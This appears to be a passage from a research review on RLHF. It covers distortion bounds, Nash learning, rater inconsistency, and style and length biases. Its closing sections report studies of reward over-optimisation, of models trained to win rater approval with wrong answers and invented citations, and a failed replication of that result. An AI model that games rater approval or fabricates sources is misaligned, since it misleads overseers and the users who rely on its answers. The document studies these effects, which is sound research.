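Gölz and colleagues show that no method can do better by constructing a group of raters whose comparisons can't be used to tell which answer is best. At β = 5, suppose that just under 20% of raters value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every comparison then comes out 50–50, because the minority's strong preference for the special answer exactly balances the majority's weak preference against it. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. Since the comparisons don't identify the special answer, any method choosing among many answers will nearly always pick a different one, and people will get about two fifths of the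 average utility they could have had.

β is hard to estimate for real raters because their choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value. The agreement between InstructGPT's contractors implies 84% accuracy. If the two answers in a pair typically differed by a third of the scale, β would be near 5, as a rough guess. At β = 5, the best possible guarantee is about 39% of the highest achievable average utility.

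All of these results take raters' values as given. Suppose frightened users value the comforting answer about the mole at 0.9 and the true one at 0.3. A method with a distortion of 1 would give them the comforting answer, and the calculated loss would be zero, even if some of them died as a result. Distortion does not include any gap between what people value and what is good for them. The results also assume that values are comparable between people, so that a gain of 0.1 matters equally whoever receives it.

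### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method, achieves the smallest possible distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, rather than scoring each answer. Voting theorists call such a mix a *maximal lottery*.

A maximal lottery assigns each answer a probability of being chosen. If one answer is drawn from it and another from any other lottery, a random rater prefers the first at least half the time, on average. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery always selects it. If the majorities form a cycle, it spreads the probability over several answers.

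The preferences of the 23 voters in the example from Conitzer and colleagues form such a cycle. A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability in proportion to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. Against C, this mix loses by 7 votes when it draws A and wins by 3 when it draws B. It draws A three times for every seven times it draws B, so the losses and wins cancel out. They also cancel out against A and against B.

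A language model can produce too many answers to list. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers approximate the game through self-play, training the model against answers from its earlier versions.

The guarantee follows from a single inequality. At β = 5, the chance that a rater picks answer x over answer y is never more than:

0.5 + 1.25 × (her value for x) − 0.49 × (her value for y)

The Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of 1.25 where the two values are equal and an average slope of 0.49 as their difference goes from 0 to 1. The inequality involves only sums and multiples of values, so it also holds for averages over many raters and for mixes of answers. A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons with the best answer, so 1.25 times the lottery's average utility is at least 0.49 times the best answer's. Its average utility is therefore at least 0.49/1.25, or about 39%, of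 the maximum.

Gölz and colleagues point out that the same argument works when both players must stay close to the starting model. It also doesn't matter how often raters compared each pair, as long as they compared every pair and there is plenty of data. But the guarantee covers only the worst case, and Nash learning can still choose the worse answer. At β = 20, it picks A over B because A wins 53% of the comparisons.

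### How much worse RLHF can do

Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF always gives the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at least about β when β is large, which is roughly twice the smallest possible distortion, and at most the square of that smallest distortion. Their proof of the upper limit uses the inequality twice, first to compare the Borda winner with the average of all the sampled answers, and then to compare that average with the best answer.

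| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Smallest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 10 | 100 |

In an example from Shirali and colleagues, the type of summary with the lowest average value wins the most comparisons. A third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The last third value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, while medium ones average 1 and nobody values them at more than that. But with β at 1, medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either rival and have the highest Borda score.

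Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. From the responses, they estimated how Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each option. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Modestly changing which options the simulated comparisons included also changed the Borda winner. Because the estimates rely on an assumed model of choice, the example shows that the two rankings can differ on realistic data, but not how often they do.

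Losses can be far greater when RLHF has to stay near the starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. For an example that fits their construction, suppose β is 10 and raters compare an expert's reply, a passable reply and a reply in rhyme. All but one in 2,000 raters value the expert's reply at 1, the passable reply at 0.1 and the rhyme at 0. The remaining raters value the rhyme at 1 and the other two replies at 0. The expert's reply appears in the comparison data 10,000 times as often as either of the others, but the starting model almost never writes it, and writes the other two equally often.

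The rhyme and the passable reply almost always lose to the expert's. The rhyme wins 0.055% of the time, mostly because of the few raters who like it, and the passable reply wins 0.037%. Raters would pick the passable reply over the rhyme 73% of the time, but they see the two together so rarely that those choices hardly affect the scores, and the rhyme scores higher. The model can't change enough to write expert replies, so training moves it towards the rhyme. Yet the passable reply's average utility is 0.1, which is 200 times the rhyme's 0.0005. Nash learning would avoid this mistake because it compares the two replies that the model can write.

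RLHF's distortion has no limit if one answer in a pair affects which other answer appears with it. Gölz and colleagues see this as a warning for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to visitors' choices between two unnamed models. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so the top model could in principle be much less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one.

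### When raters compare the starting model's own answers

The rhyme wins because raters mostly saw answers that the starting model rarely writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that this mismatch, rather than a basic flaw in RLHF, causes the exponential losses. Nika Haghtalab worked on both this paper and the earlier one, which had left open what happens without the mismatch.

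Oko and colleagues study RLHF with *reward clipping*, which limits extreme scores before they are used to train the language model. Clipping would help in the rhyme example if it raised the very low scores of the rhyme and the passable reply to the same minimum. Training would then not favour the rhyme, and the model would keep writing each reply half the time. Its average utility would be about 0.05, which is half of the maximum possible, compared with one two-hundredth of the maximum without clipping.

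They measure the mismatch by B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequency in the comparisons to its frequency in the starting model's output. For what they call a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is of the order of β × B, ignoring smaller factors. If the two frequencies differ by a factor of up to 1,000, B is about 7, so even a large mismatch causes only moderate distortion.

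When there is no mismatch, the distortion is of order β, which is the best any method can achieve up to a constant factor. For this result, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, require that both answers in every pair come independently from the starting model, that β be at least 1, and that the developer have unlimited comparisons for fitting the scores.

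The theorem in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* guarantees only that, without a mismatch, RLHF achieves average utility of at least some constant times 1/β of the maximum, which could be a small fraction at β = 10. The paper's plain-language summary goes further than this guarantee, stating that RLHF can produce a model "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". The paper does establish that disagreement among raters need not make RLHF much worse than other methods that use only comparisons. It also gives developers a reason to have raters compare answers from the model they are about to train, because comparisons of other models' answers, though often easier to obtain, can increase the mismatch.

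### What average utility hides

Even a method with a distortion of 1, the best possible, can leave a minority with nothing. Suppose 90% of raters value A at 0.8 and B at 0.7, while the other 10% value A at 0 and B at 0.8. A has the higher average utility, 0.72 against 0.71, so the method gives everyone A, including the 10% who get no value from it.

Brodkey and colleagues use the fact that chatbots with user accounts have some information about each user and can give different people different answers. If half of users value only A and the other half value only B, giving every user the same mix of answers yields an average utility of 0.5, but a chatbot with data on which half each user belongs to can achieve 1.

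Groups of users overlap, so a developer can't run Nash learning separately for each one. A user may be a parent, a beginner and over 60, but she can receive only one answer. Treating every combination of groups as its own group would leave too little data for each, since 20 groups can combine in about a million ways. Brodkey and colleagues therefore keep one mix of answers for each group. When a user arrives, their method blends the mixes of all the groups she belongs to and asks her for one comparison. It then uses her choice to adjust those mixes and their weights in the blend. The finished system averages the blends from all the rounds of training.

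With enough comparisons, the method gives every listed group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single mix for that group. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite answer, and the model can drift far enough to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons required rises slowly with the number of groups but depends heavily on their size. Covering a group with 1% of users takes ten times as many comparisons in total as covering a group with 10%.

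Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using each person's ratings both to simulate one comparison and to measure how well the result served that person. They looked at six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under the method, 1.28 under Nash learning for the whole population, and 1.12 when the four coffees were served equally often. Learning from pooled comparisons raised average utility but left several groups worse off than no learning.

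In a second test, an AI model played people of different ages, backgrounds and tastes and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.07, against 1.36 for Nash learning. Both tests were exploratory, and the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings. Every method also had to stay fairly close to an equal mix, which limited how badly any of them could do. The losses were modest even though the simulated choices strictly followed the ratings, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee. Losses on ordinary data can therefore be much smaller than the worst-case bounds.

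The guarantee covers only groups that somebody listed in advance and whose members the system can identify. It does not protect a minority that nobody listed, or a small subgroup whose needs differ from those of the rest of its group.

### Asking raters for more than one comparison

Developers could also collect better information about how strongly raters hold their preferences. At β = 20, A wins 53% of comparisons whether 40% of raters are strongly against it or everyone very slightly prefers it. If each rater judged the pair twice, without the first choice affecting the second, raters would repeat their choice about 87% of the time in the divided population, where most have clear preferences, but only 50% of the time in the nearly indifferent one. Raters may remember their first choice, so a practical version of this test would ask each rater about two different pairs.

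Halpern and colleagues report that under mild assumptions about how an answer's value to a rater depends on its features, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is. The developer could then pursue goals other than average utility. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half, but a developer who cares about equality would prefer the first. With only one comparison per rater, the developer couldn't tell which answer that was.

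Collecting a second comparison helps only if the method uses it. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss of about β/2 remains for any rule that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer in a majority vote. Most respected voting rules, including Borda, have this property. The best answer can be one that a few people need badly but that narrowly loses every vote, and only a rule that would choose such an answer could avoid the loss.

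Shirali and colleagues use the second comparison more modestly, to estimate how much raters differ over each pair. They use this estimate to approximately correct direct preference optimisation, which otherwise treats the raters' average choice as if it came from one average rater. They also found a training method that would reach the best policy exactly if every type of user judged every pair, but it learns only from the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no method that trains the language model directly can use the remaining pairs and still guarantee the right result. A developer who wants to use all the data would have to train separate reward models for different users, which would take considerable resources.

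Asking raters to pick the best of three answers can reveal more than asking them to compare pairs. Suppose half of raters rank A over C over B, and the other half rank B over C over A. Each answer wins half its comparisons against each of the others, as it would if every rater were indifferent. But when raters choose among all three, nobody picks C, whereas indifferent raters would pick it a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, under suitable assumptions, best-of-three choices identify the spread of values almost completely.

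How long a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they prefer one answer, and websites can record this time without asking further questions. Raters may decide faster when they see a larger difference between the two answers. But a rater who is tired, or who earns a fixed fee per comparison, may also choose quickly without caring much about either answer.

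## Whether ratings record stable preferences

The Bradley–Terry formula treats a rater's click as a noisy sign of how much she already values each answer. But she has to pick one, so she will click even if she has no view of the two answers or forms one only while reading them. The training data then contain a choice that doesn't reflect a lasting preference.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same survey questions months apart, their earlier answers on some political issues barely predicted their later ones. Many apparently had no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea of *non-attitudes* to RLHF. They note that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results can change greatly when "I don't know"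 is an option.

Unsteady responses don't cancel out in the total if people without an opinion share a habit, although Page and Shapiro thought they mostly do. Suppose 70% of raters have a view about two answers and prefer the shorter one by 60 to 40, while the other 30% don't care but all pick the longer one because it looks more thorough. The shorter answer then loses with 42% of the votes, however many raters take part.

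### Preferences formed while choosing

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described people who chose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. They typically chose the gamble with the better odds and bid more for the one with the bigger prize. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. People's choices also depend on wording, such as whether they read that a treatment has a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate.

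These effects tend to push most people the same way, so adding more raters won't remove them. A developer who asks for scores may still get a different winner from one who asks for comparisons.

A constructed preference can still be informative. If a rater picks the warm reply to the anxious speaker three times out of four, she has a weak preference for warmth, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. They object when her choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers.

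### Two ratings from the same person

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries talked to chatbots and rated the answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Both datasets record these judgments as scores rather than as choices between two answers. Such choices may be more consistent, because comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier than giving a score.

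The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

They also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on more than half of her similar pairs. This much higher figure seems to come from a wider pool of about 44,000 pairs, roughly the number you would get by pairing the different answers each participant saw to the same prompt. A rater has good reason to score different answers differently.

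The clearest cases in PRISM are 44 in which a participant scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers judged from the content that 25 were non-attitudes, 14 were constructed preferences, 4 were mistakes such as misreading, and 1 was a real but unsettled view. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

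These labels are interpretations, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. The wording of a greeting also has few consequences. PRISM participants scored each answer alongside other answers to the same prompt, so the same greeting may have scored 10 next to a better one and 100 next to a worse one.

In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar prompts. Four pairs differ in meaning. For example, one prompt is about gaining the trust of children under 12 online and its partner is about 14- to 16-year-olds, so different ratings may be correct. One researcher judged the other three pairs to be the same request in different words:

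| Request | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Raters whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

On the app question, more than a fifth of raters gave very different ratings to the two wordings, but the changes went in both directions, so the average moved by only about 1 point. More raters would remove that noise. On the reactor question, a similar share gave very different ratings, but the average fell by 15 points, and more raters would only measure that gap more precisely. One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But some raters may have seen a real difference between the prompts, since the first is about how to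 increase the reactor's reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms and the second is about how to maximise its power output.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by over 13 points. They conclude that inconsistent ratings push the pooled result in one direction instead of cancelling out.

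The 13-point gap is between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half, who on average rated prompts as less harmful. If both halves rated equally many prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The reversed verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn from the more consistent half reversed the verdict of panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6% figure.

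The filter also does not test whether people rate the same prompt the same way twice. The researchers used three AI models to sort the prompts into topics, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater on each topic:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings on the topic / average variance of random sets of her ratings

They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the rater's scores vary as much within a topic as across unrelated prompts. But a careful rater can also have a ratio near 1. Suppose half the prompts on every topic are innocent questions and half are dangerous requests. A rater who always scores the innocent ones 10 and the dangerous ones 90 has a ratio of about 1. A rater who scores every prompt about self-harm 90 and every prompt about privacy 20 has a ratio of 0. The filter would keep the second rater, who reacts only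 to the topic, and might remove the first, who distinguishes innocent questions from dangerous requests.

The gap between the two halves also has more than one explanation. The less consistent raters may sincerely be more lenient, or they may answer partly at random, which pulls their averages towards the middle of the scale. If most of the prompts are fairly harmful, random answers alone would make these raters look lenient. Their ratings of harmless prompts could show which explanation is right, because random answers would make those ratings too high and leniency wouldn't. Ghafouri and colleagues report the gap only as an average over all prompts, which can't distinguish between the two explanations.

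If the less consistent raters are sincerely lenient, removing them excludes a point of view. Suppose 60% of the more consistent half call a certain request harmful, but only 30% of the less consistent half do. Among all raters, 45% call it harmful, so the majority would allow the model to answer, but after filtering the majority would not. If the removed raters had answered at random, about 50% of them would have called the request harmful. Only 30% did, so at least some of them held a view.

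Age, income, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency among the 97 PluriHarms raters analysed. The filter therefore probably doesn't remove a particular demographic group, but it could still remove people from different groups who share an opinion.

Consistency is also an imperfect guide to a rater's interests. The woman with the darkened mole would pass a consistency test if fear led her to pick the comforting answer every time.

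A better test is to show each rater some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Developers could use the repeats to find which raters and topics produce inconsistent answers, then collect more votes on those topics instead of discarding raters. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting raters improves the resulting reward model.

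### Fatigue and strain

A rater's choices can also depend on how she feels at the time. She may be exhausted by her two-hundredth comparison, or upset by what she has just read. As with non-attitudes, the pooled result shifts if many tired or upset raters lean towards the same kind of answer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to study such shifts. They cite reports of workers who repeatedly see violent and abusive material, handle high daily volumes for low pay on insecure contracts, and feel pressure to continue while distressed. Most of this evidence comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and they say direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. The two kinds of work may overlap, because the same companies often supply workers for both, and raters can meet distressing material in ordinary comparisons when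 users write about abuse or suicide.

They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and strong validation and are slow to move on to advice, but they haven't tested this. If true, it would matter because these raters would shift the pooled vote. Suppose 20% of all comparisons come from strained raters, who pick the warm reply to the anxious speaker 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. The warm reply's share of the total vote rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points.

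If the warm reply's share of the votes rises from 50% to 53%, the fitted difference in score rises from 0 to about 0.12. If the starting model gives the warm and the blunt reply equally often and the penalty setting is 0.2, the trained model gives the warm one about 65% of the time, so a 3-point change in the votes produces a 15-point change in the model's behaviour.

The 3-point shift remains even if each strained rater works alone, and recruiting more raters under the same conditions won't reduce it. If raters on the same team tend to make the same errors, the result also becomes less precise. By the effective-number reasoning used earlier for voters, 1,000 raters in five teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each team, give about as much precision as 48 independent ones.

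Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- The longer raters have worked with distressing content, the more they prefer validating answers.
- Trained models show the pattern most strongly when users write about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models from companies with different raters and working conditions differ most on distressing topics.
- Affected models spend more of a reply on validation, relative to redirecting the user, than models trained under ordinary conditions.
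- When a message falls between needing support and calling for a refusal, as when someone mentions suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards support.

Only the prediction about exposure concerns raters directly, and testing it requires companies' private records. Outsiders can test some of the other predictions on public models, but a model might be warm because its developer wanted it to be. With access to the ratings, researchers could check whether choices drift during a session or after a series of disturbing prompts. If choices stayed stable after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis would be weaker.

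Strain could also work in other directions. A tired rater might reward short answers because they are quicker to read.

### Length, format and order

Raters may also respond to features of an answer that have little to do with its quality. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 PRISM participants, comparing different answers to the same prompt. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher, controlling for its other features, the model that wrote it, and its position on the screen. Lists and headings were associated with scores about 2 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with scores about 2 points lower.

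Some of the preference for longer answers is probably real. Longer answers can contain more, and participants who chose them also tended to see them as more factual and informative. Chen and colleagues detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants, and requests for shorter ones from only 7%. Their software missed most requests of both kinds, so the true shares are probably higher. Length still mattered when participants compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, but the difference fell to about 1.8 points.

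To separate style from substance, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to rewrite answers, making them, for example, wordier without adding information or full of needless jargon. They then compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with the majority choice of three people. Across all features studied, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39% of cases. For vagueness and jargon, reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

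On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features. The correlation between a feature and their choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. People and reward models agreed much more about lists, where they conflicted about 15% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data. When only one of two answers contained a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. The weak preference for jargon could arise because experts' answers contain technical terms and are also more accurate. A reward model that learns to reward the terms themselves will then overrate answers that use jargon without expertise.

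Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would leave this pattern in place. The researchers instead added comparisons in which the exaggerated version lost. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% without lowering their performance on a standard test. The improvement is modest, but it shows that some bias towards length and style comes from the learning step rather than the raters' tastes.

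Other surface effects do come from raters. In 2024 Hosking and colleagues reported that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. A larger panel would tend to repeat the mistake, because confidence impresses many raters in the same way.

Order effects are easier to correct. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters pick whichever comes first 60% of the time. If answer A always comes first, it wins 60 to 40, and adding raters only makes its false lead look more certain. Randomising the order for each rater puts A first about half the time, so its expected share is 50%. The shared error becomes noise, which averages out with more raters. No similar method works for length, because an answer keeps its length wherever it appears.

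### What people ask for and what they reward

If ratings record lasting preferences, they should be related to what people say they want. PRISM participants also described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, classified 1,500 of these descriptions and found requests for truthfulness in 49% of them. They found each other value in fewer than a quarter. The percentages are approximate because two people who independently classified a sample agreed only moderately.

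People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources for every claim, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the system to report unpopular views. Raters who choose "the more truthful answer" with these different meanings in mind may each be consistent, so showing them the same items twice would not reveal the difference. Adding raters would show more precisely which meaning is most common, but the reward model would still treat all the clicks as answers to one question.

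Many participants also distinguished what a system should do by default from what it should do on request. Someone might want neutral answers about politics unless she asks for an argument on one side. A click on the neutral answer records her choice for that prompt but not her rule about when answers should be neutral.

Chen and colleagues tested whether participants rewarded the qualities they had called important. Before using the chatbots, participants rated the importance of seven qualities, including factual accuracy, safety and creativity. The researchers first measured each quality by a feature of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety and the number of figures and names for factual content. On average, participants who rated a quality as more important did not reliably give more weight to the corresponding text feature.

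The result changed when the researchers measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. People who cared relatively more about a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. The link disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities. This is good evidence that ratings contain lasting preferences, not just momentary reactions. A developer who tests stated priorities against crude counts of words could therefore wrongly conclude that people don't know what they want.

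But raters can misjudge whether an answer has the qualities they value. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual, so someone who values accuracy might reward length without intending to. If many raters make the same inference, they share an error even though each has a stable and sensible preference.

Concrete requests predicted ratings better than general priorities did. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their ratings of the seven general qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

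Individual tastes were stable enough to detect but hard to use for prediction. Participants had a median of six conversations each, too few to estimate one person's tastes reliably. When Chen and colleagues predicted which answers people would prefer in new conversations, adding personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what participants preferred overall improved it by 1.11 points. A developer who wants to learn one person's tastes therefore needs many more ratings from that person, rather than more raters.

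## Whether the systems being rated mislead their raters

A rater who values accuracy still has to work out which answer is accurate. Suppose two replies about the darkened mole both cite medical studies, but one of the studies doesn't exist. Checking would take ten minutes and the rater has two, so she may well pick the reply with the invented study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes checking as the expensive step that developers skip when they collect preferences. Without it, raters can't tell real sources from invented ones.

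Training makes a model more likely to write whatever raters score highly, including answers that score highly only because raters misjudge them. Raters' mistakes can therefore lead to more of the same mistakes, which wouldn't happen if the answers never changed.

### Why selection magnifies errors

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of how well it serves raters' interests and an error that all raters share. Both parts vary from answer to answer, each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and neither depends on the other. By a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, choosing answers for their high scores then gives, on average:

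real gain = gain in score × var(interest) / (var(interest) + var(error))

Both gains are measured relative to the average answer, and var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is error. Suppose true quality and the raters' shared error each have a standard deviation of 1, and a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. That answer will typically score about 3.5 above average but be only about 1.8 better than average. The raters' error averages zero across all answers, but they overrate this one by about 1.8. Because they share the error, adding more raters would not reduce it.

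### Over-optimisation

In this simple model, selecting harder always helps, even if the real gain is only half the apparent one. Gao and colleagues found that in practice it can start to do harm. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against these smaller reward models.

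At first, the gold model's scores rose along with the smaller model's. Beyond a certain point they fell, while the smaller model's scores kept rising. This is *reward over-optimisation*. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the best, a short formula fitted the gold scores well:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler distance from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this finding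 might depend on their settings.

As Gao and colleagues point out, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall. A rare but large error can. Suppose honest answers have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and raters judge them correctly. One answer in 1,000 is worthless but so convincing that raters score it above every honest answer. A developer who keeps the top-scoring answer gets these results:

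| Number of answers to choose from | Average true value of the top-scoring answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |

A developer choosing among 10 answers mostly benefits from the raters' good judgment. But a list of 1,000 will probably include at least one bad answer convincing enough that raters score it highest.

Direct preference optimisation and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in them too. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. It is less clear how quickly more data reduces the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for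 reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model was right by definition, so its scores fell because the smaller model failed to imitate it. If people had been in the gold model's place, they would have liked the answers less and less, and a developer who asked them would have noticed. The raters' own mistakes are harder to detect because approval can keep rising while the answers get no better.

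### Raters who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this second problem in two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

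The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs, one with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one with a reward model based on visitors' choices on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their raters, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

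Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and no rater knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
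|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' outputs more often, although those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. By Condorcet's theorem, a larger panel of such raters tends to be less accurate.

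The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In both reading runs, approval of these wrong answers rose from below half to above half. If all the wrong answers were equally convincing and raters erred independently, a large panel would have rejected them before training and approved them afterwards.

Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the run, made more errors after the training, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

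Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. The models became more accurate, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than in the main runs. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, made the other models misleading. But overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, training rewarded the right choice but not a good explanation, and unconvincing explanations left many raters unsure. A developer who relied on approval would have undervalued the more accurate models.

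### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The training program cut each story so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the shortened versions no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. In terms of the earlier formula, the score carried almost no information about correctness, so almost any gain in score from training was error.

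A rerun of the Chatbot Arena version gave both models the full story. This required a newer language model that could read longer texts, Llama 3.1, which was also instructed to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. When the cuts were put back but the new model and instructions were kept, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended partly on the older model or its instructions.

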